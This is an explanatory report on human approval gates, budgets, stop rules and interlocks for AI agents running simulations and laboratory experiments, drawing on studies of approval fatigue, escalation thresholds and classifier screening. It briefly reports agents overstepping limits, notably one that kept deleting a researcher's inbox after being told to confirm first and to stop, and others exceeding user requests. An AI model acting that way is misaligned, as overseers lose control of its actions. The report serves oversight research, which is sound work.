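# Human approval, budgets and stop rules for AI agents that run costly computations and laboratory experiments

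## Agents that run simulations and laboratory experiments

An AI agent is a language model that plans steps, calls tools or instruments, reads the results and decides what to do next. Scientists use agents to run quantum-chemistry calculations, mix liquid formulations, operate small chemical reactors and test recipes for making proteins. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments and automated equipment carries them out, in repeated rounds. A campaign is a series of experiments or computations run towards one objective. The people responsible for a campaign may be asleep or in another city while it uses up their money and samples, so their control depends largely on what they decided before it started.

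### The agent loop and the experimental cycle

An agent works in a loop. The model receives a goal and a record of previous actions and results, then chooses an action, such as starting a calculation or requesting a measurement. A tool carries out the action and returns a result, which is added to the record before the model chooses again. The loop ends when the model's output indicates that the task is finished, unless someone has built in another way to end it.

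Chemists describe their work as a design-make-test-analyse cycle, in which the analysis of one experiment informs the design of the next. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and Katzenburg (2026) placed an agent between analysis and the next design. People set the limits of the campaign, and any operation that would change the state of the equipment needed authorization and a validity check. Within those limits, the agent submitted measurement jobs, read mass spectra, flagged failed experiments and ranked a set of oxidants. Its ranking matched that of a conventional script, and organic chemists confirmed its reading of the spectra.

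King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, divides the cycle into more steps, one of which is translating the chosen experiment into a protocol that machines can execute. A mistake in this step can produce wrong instructions even when the idea behind the experiment is sound.

Design and analysis incur model fees and use computer time. Physical action and irreversible spending begin when the laboratory makes something, such as when a robot dispenses a reagent, uses part of a sample or heats a vessel. Testing then occupies an instrument and may also consume the sample. In a purely computational campaign, a simulation replaces making and testing, and a bad run wastes computing time and money.

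*La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports these costs in unusual detail for an agent that sets up and supervises campaigns. Five computational campaigns each cost between $7 and $53 in language-model fees. A campaign on a real flow reactor, which runs a reaction in a continuous stream, cost about $110 in fees, more than the chemistry the agent was directing. The reactor was in use for 34 of the campaign's 128 hours, and the agent was active for a little over two.

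### Choosing the next experiment

Suppose a chemist wants the highest possible yield from a reaction and can vary the temperature, the time and the amount of catalyst. Each trial takes an hour and uses up material, so the chemist can't test every combination. Bayesian optimization is a method that chooses each costly experiment using a statistical model of the results so far, called the surrogate model. For any untested settings, this model predicts a result and estimates the uncertainty, which is usually small near settings already tested and large far from them. An acquisition function combines the prediction and uncertainty into one score for each candidate set of settings. The laboratory runs the candidate with the best score, the software refits the surrogate model with the new result, and the process repeats.

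A common score is expected improvement, the average amount by which a candidate should beat the best result so far, counting a failure to beat it as zero. The formula is E[max(y − y_best, 0)], where y is the candidate's uncertain result. For example, if the best yield so far is 50% and candidate A will certainly give 52%, A's expected improvement is 2 points. If candidate B is equally likely to give 40% or 60%, its average yield is only 50%, but its expected improvement is 5 points (half of a 10-point gain), so the method picks B. Scoring candidates this way leads Bayesian optimization to try uncertain regions. The score also tends to shrink as promising candidates run out, so some stop rules use it.

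Other campaigns aim to learn rather than to maximize a quantity. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) describes a loop for this, which consists of choosing the experiment that would be most informative given current beliefs, observing the outcome and updating the beliefs.

*Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026) points out that in standard Bayesian optimization the user fixes the surrogate, the acquisition function, the search bounds and the division into objectives and constraints at the start, whereas a person optimizing by hand would revise all of these as evidence came in. In the paper's approach, a language-model agent makes these revisions while a statistical program tracks the uncertainty.

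It is unsettled whether the language model should also pick the experiments itself. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, replaced the true outcomes with randomly shuffled ones and found that the agents performed just as well, so the agents were evidently relying on what they already knew about the subject and ignoring the data. In *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* (2026), a benchmark of more recent agents on software tasks, an agent in full control scored 0.569, against 0.451 for a conventional optimizer with fixed settings. But handing the search to a numerical optimizer after the agent's first choices scored 0.570, which suggests that much of the agent's advantage came from those choices. Cissé, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had roughly similar results in *Can we automate scientific reasoning in closed-loop experiments using large language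 models?* According to Möller and colleagues' summary of that paper, hybrids of a language model and an optimizer beat Bayesian optimization alone, especially when the language model supplied the first hypotheses, though in some settings the language model did as well or better without the optimizer.

In *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment*, Yeow, Xiao and colleagues gave a language-model agent and a team of chemists the same budget of 160 physical experiments, with 25 variables to set. According to Möller and colleagues, the agent kept to a narrow group of formulations and made silent reasoning errors that only human inspection caught, while the chemists found a catalyst that was more active on average. The chemists spent 34.7 person-hours thinking, compared with about one hour for the agent.

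Choosing experiments with a statistical optimizer also helps whoever supervises the campaign. The optimizer in Möller and colleagues' system stores the prediction, uncertainty and score behind every suggestion, so a supervisor can look up why it proposed an experiment. When a language model chooses the experiment itself, it gives an explanation in prose, but that explanation may not be the actual reason for the choice.

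### The GPT-5 and Ginkgo Bioworks study

In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, which operates a robotic laboratory in Boston, reported a much larger campaign. It sought the lowest cost per gram for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of extracted cell machinery, without living cells. The test protein glows green, so a plate reader can measure how much of it a mixture has made.

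*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues) describes six rounds of experiments in which GPT-5, a model from August 2025 that has since been superseded, designed plates of 384 small wells. Each plate typically held 78 different mixtures in four copies each, plus controls. Robots dispensed the liquids, incubated the plates, usually for 20 hours, and measured the glow, and the results went back to the model. The first round used 146 plates, and the model had no earlier data for it. The six rounds used 480 plates and tested 29,527 distinct mixtures. The headline total of more than 36,000 mixtures on over 580 plates covers the whole six months of work. The best mixture made protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698.

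GPT-5 selected the ingredients and amounts for each mixture. It also analysed the data, recorded its reasoning in a notebook and proposed more than 20 new reagents, several of which were used in the best recipes.

Software then checked every design before a robot ran it. The team used Pydantic, a library that tests data against a declared structure, to enforce the plate layout, the controls, the number of replicates, the permitted volumes and the stock on hand. Enough designs failed that the team asked GPT-5 for twice as many as it needed. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) states that the checks were meant to prevent "paper experiments", which read well but could not be carried out by a robot. The team chose among the valid designs using a second language model in some rounds, random selection in others and an expert-written scoring guide in the last.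 It could not establish that designs the second model scored higher were better.

People still chose the problem, the objective and the guardrails, Buntz (2026) reports in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, based on an interview with Ginkgo's co-founder Reshma Shetty. Ginkgo staff wrote every protocol that drove the instruments, prepared the cell extract, the DNA and the reagent stocks, and loaded and unloaded the machines. When GPT-5's notebook entries flagged differences of more than 40% between identical wells, staff reformulated the stocks and brought the typical variation down to 17%. They also ran by hand the 2-millilitre tubes that produced the $422 figure. On the robots' 384-well plates, the same mixture yielded about a tenth as much protein per litre.

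It is hard to say how much of the gain came from the model. The biggest jump came in the fourth round, when the team gave GPT-5 internet access, analysis tools and the rival group's paper, but also switched to better DNA and cell extract. Michael Jewett, whose laboratory held the record, called the winning recipe "broadly similar" to its own. The division of labour is clearer than the model's share of the gain, and more useful for questions of control.

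### Waste, false findings and physical harm

Two of the 480 plates had fundamental design flaws that nobody noticed until the robots had run them. For one plate, GPT-5 wrote code that divided by a million instead of a thousand when converting nanolitres to microlitres, so every mixture contained only glucose and ribose. For the other, it overrode a fixed buffer volume to make room for more reagents, and the wells exceeded their specified volume. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* gives a different account of what appears to be the second error. It reports that the model set the amount of water to a negative number, and that technicians saw the problem but ran the plate anyway at a slightly larger volume.

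This is waste, the mildest kind of failure, and wasting two plates out of 480 is tolerable. People also run experiments that fail. In the flow-reactor comparison by Möller and colleagues, the human-directed campaign had 27 experiments with zero yield and the agent's had two, though the people ran about twice as many experiments and reached a higher final yield (70.9% against 58.8%).

False findings are harder to notice because the campaign continues normally. Möller and colleagues describe an agent that was searching for a mixture of ethanol and a detergent whose droplets would meet a surface at an angle of 65°. Its script recorded any failed experiment as 180°, the worst possible value. An early suggestion called for more ethanol than the equipment could dispense, so the script recorded 180°, and the next eight suggestions all stayed below 20% ethanol. Later, a lamp behind the droplet shifted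 slightly, and the camera lost the outline of two droplets at 30 to 36% ethanol, close to the best results so far. The script recorded these as 180° too, which led the surrogate model to avoid the most promising region. When the agent reviewed the results, it traced the fault to the script and, with the operator's approval, restarted from only the valid measurements.

False findings can also be published. A 2023 paper in *Nature* reported that the A-Lab in Berkeley, a self-driving laboratory for inorganic materials, had made dozens of new materials within days. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, the paper needed a correction after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims.

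Unlike agents that only write, these agents can cause physical harm. King observes that a false statement in text is undesirable, while a wrong command to a laboratory can damage equipment, waste scarce materials or create a safety hazard. The flaws that Smith and colleagues report only wasted plates, but the task carried little risk because it used tiny volumes of water-based mixtures at 30 °C. A unit error of the same size in the setting of a furnace or a gas valve could be dangerous.

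### Four controls

An approval gate is a point where the software stops until a person agrees to let it continue. AutoLabs writes protocols ready for laboratory hardware, and a person must verify each one before execution, according to the review *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026). In the flow-reactor campaign, an on-site technician had to certify that the vials were where the software expected them before any chemistry could begin. A gate can catch waste, a false finding or a hazard, but only if the fault is visible in what the person checks. Each approval also takes a person's time, and a laboratory that runs overnight must either wait for someone to approve or run without the gate.

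A hard budget is a limit on money, time, samples or runs that software enforces whatever the agent decides, so it works even when nobody is awake. It limits waste but does not make the agent spend more wisely, since the agent can still use its whole allowance in the wrong region. The limit also has to cover the right resources. On the flow reactor, a cap on chemicals alone would have left out the language model, which cost more.

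A stop rule is a condition, fixed in advance, that ends or pauses a campaign. The droplet campaign was to stop once a measurement fell within one degree of 65°. The closest it got was 67.8°, so the rule was never triggered and the work ended because time ran short. A rule triggered only by success should therefore be paired with a budget. The flow reactor's rule would halt the campaign after five experiments in a row with no detectable product, because such a streak is more likely to come from a broken instrument than from bad chemistry. This kind of rule helps prevent false findings as well as waste.

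The last defence against physical harm is an interlock, a hardware or control-system device that blocks an unsafe action whatever command arrives. It does not assess whether an experiment is worth doing, so it would not have stopped the plate of sugar. A validation schema like Ginkgo's is not an interlock, because it checks designs on their way to the robots and cannot stop a command that reaches them by another route. The service that guarded the flow reactor was closer to one. It ran on the robot's own computer and refused any request that conflicted with the robot's recorded state or exceeded what the mounted hardware could do. Möller and colleagues argue that deterministic interlocks and explicit human authorization should continue to limit agents as they gain more access to laboratory sensing and control. Preventing harm also takes more than blocking commands. When a rack jams at the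 A-Lab at night, the robots halt and a graduate student gets an alert, but a furnace that is already hot stays hot until something lowers its temperature.

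## Choosing which steps need a person's approval

Each approval takes someone's attention, and a campaign with hundreds of steps can require more attention than anyone has. Whoever sets up the run has to decide which steps need a person's approval, which ones software can approve and which ones it should refuse. Most of the relevant measurements come from coding and other computer tasks, so they apply to laboratories only by analogy.

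### Sorting the steps

Four properties of a step matter most in deciding whether it needs a person's approval. Reversibility is whether anyone can undo the step. An agent can restore an overwritten file from a backup, but nobody can take a reagent back out of a mixture. Cost includes money, instrument time and samples. Hazard is the harm the step could do to people or equipment. Confidence is how likely the step is to work as intended.

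Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, sort actions by reversibility and by how much damage a mistake would do. Their gate then applies three sets of rules in a fixed order: deny rules block dangerous actions unconditionally, allow rules let low-risk actions through without a prompt, and the last set sends every other action, including any that nobody anticipated, to a person.

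Le Cong, an associate professor at Stanford University, recommends a similar default for laboratories. He told the biotechnology news outlet GEN that scientists should add a sentence to the agent's instructions: "Any actions not explicitly stated in the protocol need human approval." An instruction is weaker than a gate, though, because the model may not follow it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. The default is safer when the software that passes commands to the instruments enforces it.

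Reversibility needs a looser definition in a laboratory than in coding. Hardly any physical step is strictly reversible, so a rule that stopped the agent before every irreversible action would stop it each time a robot dispensed a drop of liquid. A more useful test is whether the laboratory could replace what the step uses up. The table applies this test to an invented reactor campaign.

| Step | If it goes wrong | Treatment |
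|---|---|---|
| Read a stored spectrum or refit the surrogate model | Someone repeats it | Run |
| Dispense a stocked reagent within the approved range | A few dollars of material lost | Run, and charge it to the budget |
| Start a simulation that will occupy a cluster for a week | A large bill | Ask |
| Use the last of a sample that took months to make | An irreplaceable loss | Ask |
| Change the objective or discard measurements | A false finding | Ask |
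| Heat a vessel beyond its rating | Injury or damage | Refuse |

Changing the objective costs nothing and is quick to reverse, but it still needs a person's approval because it affects every later experiment. Recording failed droplet measurements as 180° damaged later experiments in this way.

Programmers already choose which steps need approval in roughly this way. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) examined a public collection of agent loops and found that 36% of them included human approval, mostly for actions that were destructive, financial, external or in live systems.

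### The escalation rule

Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, condenses the sorting into one rule. The agent asks a person if any of these conditions holds:

- p < τ, where p is the predicted chance of success and τ is a confidence threshold
- the action is on a list of irreversible actions
- the cost is greater than B, the most the agent may spend without asking

Any one condition is enough to require approval, so an agent that is 99% sure of a step must still ask before using up the last sample. Roitman suggests a confidence threshold of 0.9 for a medical agent and 0.5 for one that summarizes text, but these are rules of thumb, not measurements.

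DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, use the costs of errors and reviews to set the confidence level below which an agent should ask a person. If the agent acts, the expected loss is (1 − p) × L, where p is the probability that the agent is right and L is the cost of an error. If it asks, the cost is r, the price of a review. Asking is therefore cheaper when p is below 1 − r/L. If an error costs four times as much as a review, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 75% sure. With a $10 review and a $5,000 error, the threshold is 99.8%, so nearly every decision goes to a person.

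That derivation assumes the reviewer is always right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) instead gives the reviewer a probability q of being right, which changes the threshold at the last step of a task to q − r/L. An agent that is 95% likely to be right should therefore not hand that decision to a reviewer who is right 90% of the time, however small r is.

The rule's weak point is p, because language models' estimates of their own chances of success are poor. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had eight models predict recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or a guest cancelled a hotel booking, and then either act on the prediction or refer the decision to a person. The models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition. Some tended to act even when their predictions were little better than chance, while others referred the decision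 to a person even when they were over 90% accurate. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted which it would do.

These were mostly small models and none of the tasks came from a laboratory, but one result is useful anywhere. After the researchers trained one model to work out the expected cost from a stated accuracy, its choices were almost perfect. When they withheld the stated accuracy, the model had to supply its own figure and its score fell to about 84%, so the harder part is getting a trustworthy p, not doing the arithmetic.

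A laboratory can often estimate p from the share of past runs of the same protocol that succeeded, or from the surrogate model's uncertainty, instead of relying on the agent's own opinion. Roitman also proposes watching for results that contradict the agent's starting assumptions and for spending that outpaces progress on the task. The other two conditions deserve more weight than the first because they don't depend on the agent's self-knowledge. Software can check them by looking up an action in a list and comparing a price with a limit.

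### What people catch when software asks them

An approval requirement also needs a reviewer who will notice a bad step. The most data on this is about Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. Claude Code has traditionally asked users for permission before running commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these single-step prompts but reject 39% of the whole plans the agent presents.

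The 97% figure doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve them too. In a separate experiment, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Testers refused the command 13.6% of the time. An automated classifier, a language model that reviews each action before it happens, blocked 89% of the same commands. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused only six that the classifier had allowed.

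The testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This decline is called approval fatigue, and it happens because people get used to confirming and stop reading.

These numbers warrant caution. Anthropic was evaluating its own product and published the results to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The testers were doing coding work in a test environment, so they had no project of their own to lose. Those who reached the dangerous command late may also have differed from those who reached it early, for instance by clicking faster.

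Anthropic's data from real use also favour the classifier, but are no easier to interpret. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained severe harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. A model graded the sessions, and people who choose manual approval may do different work from those who choose the classifier. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agreed that confirmation fatigue is real but noted that the classifier would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims that the classifier resists attacks hidden in the material an agent reads.

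People can do much better than a 13.6% catch rate. Yan asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who approved each action separately blocked 59.6% of the overreach. The prompts were in plain language and named the data, the recipient or the amount of money. The actions also differed from a destructive command. They included phoning the airport, which 30 of 34 participants allowed, and buying a $25 lounge pass, which most refused. The two catch rates therefore aren't directly comparable, but they make it unlikely that 13.6% is a fixed rate for human reviewers.

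In Yan's study, showing reviewers fewer prompts saved effort but did not make them more vigilant. A second group saw only ten of the 18 actions, because a model had already approved eight harmless ones, and this group blocked 53.9% of the overreach. Vigilance may not have improved because 18 prompts are too few to tire anyone.

Bad approvals also have causes other than fatigue. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when a deadline was close. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of the reports, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect, so a user who approved a routine-looking script authorized whatever code it contained. A laboratory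 prompt that read only "Run protocol 7?" would have the same defect.

Bad approvals are a particular problem for software that learns when to ask. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) describes a system that automates research from the literature search to the draft paper and pauses less often at stages where the researcher has usually said yes. If the researcher approved out of habit or haste, the system will ask for fewer approvals at the stages where they had stopped reading the requests. A long run of approvals is a safe reason to ask less often only if someone has checked that the reviewer would have noticed a bad request.

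### How extra gates can make review worthless

Suppose a step has a 2% chance of causing a $5,000 loss, which is $100 on average, and a review takes $10 of someone's time. The review is worth its cost only if the reviewer catches more than 10% of bad steps. A reviewer who catches 17% saves $17 on average, $7 more than the review costs, but one who catches 5% saves only $5, so the laboratory would do better to skip the review.

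The catch rate, c, also changes the threshold in the escalation rule. A review is now worthwhile when (1 − p) × c × L is greater than r, so the agent should ask when p is below 1 − r/(c × L). The threshold is 98.8% for the reviewer who catches 17% and 96% for the one who catches 5%. The step in the example has a 98% chance of going well, so it is worth showing to the first reviewer but not to the second.

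Now suppose a campaign has five such steps, and a cautious manager also adds gates to 50 harmless ones. With five gates, the reviews cost $50 and save $85. With 55 gates, they cost $550. If the risky steps come last, when the reviewer is catching 5%, the reviews save only $25. Even the original five gates are then not worth having, because they still cost $50.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, finds the same pattern in a simulation of 125 coding-agent actions, many of them deliberately hard to judge. The simulated reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first 25 reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. When every action went to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when only 64% of actions were sent for review. Turan says this result follows from the assumed fatigue and is not a finding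 about real people, so the simulation supports the logic of the argument but not any particular number of approval gates.

Requiring approval can be worthwhile even when the reviewer is tired, if the possible loss is large enough. If a step has a 2% chance of causing a $50,000 loss, a $10 review that catches 5% of bad steps saves $50 on average. Careful review can be worthwhile at lower stakes too. When the expected loss is $100, a review that costs $50 and catches 60% of bad steps saves $60, for a net gain of $10, compared with $7 from a quick glance. A laboratory should therefore require approval for the few steps that could do the most damage, and give the reviewer time to read each request properly.

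The catch rate in a laboratory could be very different. A chemist who gets three requests a day about her own samples may catch far more faulty requests than a paid tester on the fiftieth prompt. A laboratory could measure its own rate as the vendor did, by occasionally adding a faulty request to the queue and ensuring that nothing runs if someone approves it.

### People at the choice of the next experiment

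The choice of the next experiment is an obvious candidate for human approval because all later work depends on it. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested how well agents make this choice, using 20 tasks built from real records of wet-lab work (experiments on physical samples) in drug discovery and genomics. In each task, the agent received the records that existed when the laboratory had to make a decision, and had to commit to a next step. Each answer was marked against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory had decided.

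The best of five agents, GPT-6 Astra, met 40.8% of the criteria, and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents were better at reading evidence than at acting on it, passing 47% of the criteria about what something was but 21% of those that required choosing, committing or ranking. None passed any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first. In a drug-response task, four of the five designed the test the laboratory wanted but ranked it second.

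This is fairly direct evidence for having a person choose, and the time involved often favours it too. A biological experiment can take weeks because cells need time to grow, so an hour of a scientist's time adds little. In Yeow and colleagues' catalyst contest, the chemists spent far more hours thinking than the agent did and outperformed it on average, which suggests that the time is not wasted.

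However, the benchmark counts the laboratory's decision as the right answer, even though another competent biologist might have decided differently and the laboratory may have been wrong. It has only 20 tasks, and each agent ran each task once. Its makers reworked any task that proved trivially easy, which lowers scores. Their company, Gamow Labs, sells this kind of data, so it gains from showing that agents need it.

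In a follow-up test, Reilly and colleagues took five core decisions that every agent had got wrong and added one sentence to each task, which pointed to evidence without giving the answer. GPT-6 Astra then got all five right. In the drug-response task, the sentence was "Rank first the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander", and the score rose from 4 of 20 criteria to 15. A scientist might therefore achieve more by stating such a principle before the run than by approving each choice during it. But whoever wrote the hints already knew what the agent had missed, whereas a scientist starting a campaign would have to guess which principle would matter.

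Approving an experiment is also different from choosing one. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* cites a study in which users trusted plausible-looking plans too readily, and an agent that interprets evidence well but ranks experiments badly will produce such plans. To get the scientist's own judgement, the software could show two or three candidate experiments and have the scientist rank them before it shows the agent's ranking.

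All of this applies only weakly to routine optimization. LabBench is about decisions between different kinds of experiment, such as which mechanism to test. A statistical optimizer can choose which temperature to try next, and a bad choice may waste an hour. Nobody could have inspected each of the 29,527 mixtures in the GPT-5 and Ginkgo campaign. A person's approval is more useful when a campaign changes direction, for instance when the agent proposes dropping a hypothesis, adding a new measurement or committing several weeks to one line of work.

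### Approving everything, approving once, or letting software screen

Tobias and Wahab (2025) take the strictest position in *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories*, a review of the technology and its policy implications. They want humans who understand the experiment to be accountable for it, and to review and approve all experimental plans and executable code. Reviewers would check the properties of the chemicals, the identity of any biological strains, and the plans for responding to spills and disposing of waste. Tobias and Wahab ask developers to make this review easier with visual symbols and short plain-language summaries, and to prevent anyone from altering the plan or code after approval.

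Their case rests on accountability and distance. A machine may work with hazardous materials for weeks at a time, and in a cloud laboratory, which customers operate remotely, nobody who knows the experiment may be close enough to step in. Such a person would know, for example, to check for dangerous chemical combinations. Roitman's rule requires less review, since it sends a person only the steps that meet one of its three conditions. The Claude Code figures lend some support to reviewing plans, since users evidently do object to them, although a programmer may reject a plan because it is inelegant rather than dangerous. The same figures are evidence against reviewing every piece of code, because the testers did worst at line-by-line approval. Approving every plan is also harder in a closed loop, because the plan changes after every round and someone must be available each time.

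Approving a campaign once lets the reviewer read one document while fresh, when people catch the most. In the oxidant-screening campaign of Liu and colleagues, the researcher approved a set of limits and the agent then chose measurements without asking about each one. But deciding in advance is hard. A third group in Yan's study wrote standing rules for four categories of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who reviewed each action. The rules themselves explain little of the difference. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, and then approved 67% of the overreach they saw, compared with 40% in the group without rules.

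Yan's participants were consumers dealing with email and travel, so the result may not carry over to scientists setting numerical ranges. It does suggest avoiding campaign limits that only list things to ask about later. Limits save attention only if they settle questions in advance, for example by stating a maximum temperature or a number of samples.

The third approach is to have software screen routine steps and send only the rest to people. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft proposed this in a US government consultation, with only higher-impact or uncertain actions going to a human reviewer. It also cites evidence that experienced users of Anthropic's agents approve more actions automatically but interrupt the agent more often, so they shift some of their oversight from approving actions to monitoring them.

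Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the software screens an agent's actions. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, run without a check, and so do edits inside the project, which the user can undo. A classifier checks everything else. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. After the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops and asks the user.

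In an early evaluation, this classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

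A laboratory can't use that classifier unchanged, because whether "add 5 millilitres from vial 3" is safe depends on what is in the vial, which the command doesn't state. A laboratory also can't undo most mistakes the way a programmer can, by restoring an earlier version. Laboratory screening works better when it compares a request with recorded facts, as Ginkgo's checks on volumes and stock did.

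The three approaches suit different parts of the same campaign, so they conflict less than they seem to. Even requiring approval for all code can be practical if people write the instrument protocols and the agent only fills in values, as in the Ginkgo campaign. The reviewer then has to read the code only once, and new code becomes rare enough to justify stopping for approval.

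## Entering an expert's knowledge before the run

In the follow-up to LabBench, adding one sentence to each task was enough for an agent to correct five decisions it had got wrong. A language model can use such a sentence, but the statistical optimizer that picks experiments in many self-driving laboratories works with numbers. Unless someone supplies the information in a form it can use, it starts a campaign with nothing to indicate that a reaction needs heat. A typed expert prior is an expert's belief entered in a declared form, such as a range or a guess at the best settings, so that software can check it and use it. The expert writes it once, before the run, instead of having to give attention at every step.

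### Four forms of prior

The chemist from the earlier example is adjusting temperature, time and catalyst to raise a reaction's yield. The table shows four things she might know and how she could enter them.

| Form | Example entry | What software can check |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted or forbidden range | Temperature from 40 to 110 °C | The units match, the lower limit is below the upper one, and every proposed experiment falls inside |
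| Guess at the best settings | Best near 80 °C, 90% sure it is between 70 and 90 °C | The guess lies inside the permitted range; later, whether the best results fell in the interval |
| Shape of the response | Yield rises with catalyst, then levels off at 5% | The variable exists and has a stated direction; later, whether the measurements rise |
| Preference between outcomes | 70% yield at 95% purity beats 80% yield at 85% purity | Both outcomes are complete, and the preferences don't run in a circle |

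Software couldn't do any of this with a note that reads "keep it fairly warm and go easy on the catalyst". A language model could interpret the note, but it might interpret it differently the next time, and nobody could say afterwards whether the results had contradicted the note. Entering a belief doesn't make it true, and an entry of 80 °C will pass every check even if the chemist meant 60 °C.

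The forms also affect the search differently. Hvarfner, Stoll and colleagues (2022) warn in *πBO* that narrowing the range can cut out good regions and lead to poor results. The laboratory never measures anything outside the range, so no result can show that the expert set it too narrowly. A shape helps the surrogate model predict results but generally doesn't direct the search to a particular region. Experts often know which settings tend to work, so a guess at the best settings is usually the easiest form for them to supply.

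Preferences are useful when the objective is hard to write down, for instance when the chemist wants both yield and purity but can't say how much of one she would trade for the other. *LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lets the person in charge answer questions in ordinary language. A language model asks about general goals before the first experiment and about actual results after each batch. It then uses the answers to compare results in pairs and label the better one in each. A surrogate model fits a hidden score to the labels, and an ordinary acquisition function picks the next batch. One remark can settle many pairs. If there are twenty results, and so 190 pairs, "never below 90% purity" settles every pair in which only one result meets that standard. The surrogate model allows for wrong labels, especially between results with similar scores, so a few mistakes have limited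 effect.

LILO uses beliefs about good settings less, because the language model reads them only to choose the first batch. On simulated test problems, such as a car crash and indoor comfort, LILO beat optimizers that accept only structured feedback, most clearly when feedback was scarce. In a laboratory, the language model's labels would in effect define the objective, so a person should check a sample of them before the campaign spends much.

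### A prior that fades

A guess at the best settings is most valuable when there are few results, and it should count for less as results accumulate. Hvarfner and colleagues achieve this with one multiplication:

weighted score = score × π(x)^(β/n)

Here x is a candidate set of settings, and the score is usually its expected improvement. The prior, π(x), is the expert's probability that x is the best choice. n is the number of experiments chosen so far, including the current one, and β is a measure of the expert's confidence.

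Suppose the chemist thinks the best temperature is four times as likely to be near 80 °C as near 50 °C, and sets β to 10. At the first experiment the exponent is 10, so the prior favours 80 °C by a factor of 4¹⁰, or over a million, and the opening choices follow the expert almost regardless of what the surrogate model predicts. At the fifth experiment the exponent is 2 and the factor is 16, so a candidate at 50 °C would need more than 16 times the expected improvement of one at 80 °C to be chosen over it. The factor falls to 4 by the tenth experiment and to about 1.3 by the fiftieth, when the exponent is 0.2.

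The right β therefore depends on the length of the campaign. In a later comparison, *HAPBO* (Giroux, Guay Hottin and Bonizzato, 2026) set β to a tenth of the planned number of experiments, so a β of 10 suits a campaign of 100. In a campaign of 12, a β of 10 would still favour 80 °C by a factor of 3 at the last experiment. With a β of 1.2, that factor would start at about 5 and fall to 1.15 by the end.

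Without the fading exponent, a poor prior would slow the search permanently. But the exponent depends only on the number of experiments, not on their results, so a correct prior fades as fast as an incorrect one. The method also requires the prior to be above zero everywhere, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero, so its effect would never fade.

### From sentences to a belief function

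Few chemists could write down a probability distribution over three variables, so HapBO, the method that Giroux and colleagues propose, starts from sentences. The expert fills in a card describing the system, the objective, and the settings and their ranges, and adds her beliefs in her own words. A language model translates the card into a small formal language with a fixed vocabulary of peaks, trends, thresholds, trade-offs between two variables, regions to avoid and exact values at known points. For example, "It works best around 80 °C, almost certainly between 70 and 90" would become a peak on the temperature axis, with a centre, a 90% interval, a weight and a label recording that the user stated it.

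A validator rejects any unknown term or out-of-range value and returns the error to the language model, which gets up to four attempts to correct it. Then an ordinary program compiles the document. It draws each belief as a curve, adds the curves according to their weights, subtracts the penalties and rescales the total to run from 0 to 1. In the example, the curve is a bell with a standard deviation of about 6 °C, so at 90 °C it has fallen to about a quarter of its height. The compiler involves no language model and no randomness, so the same document always gives the same belief function. The optimizer multiplies each candidate's score by

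1 − α + α × π(x)

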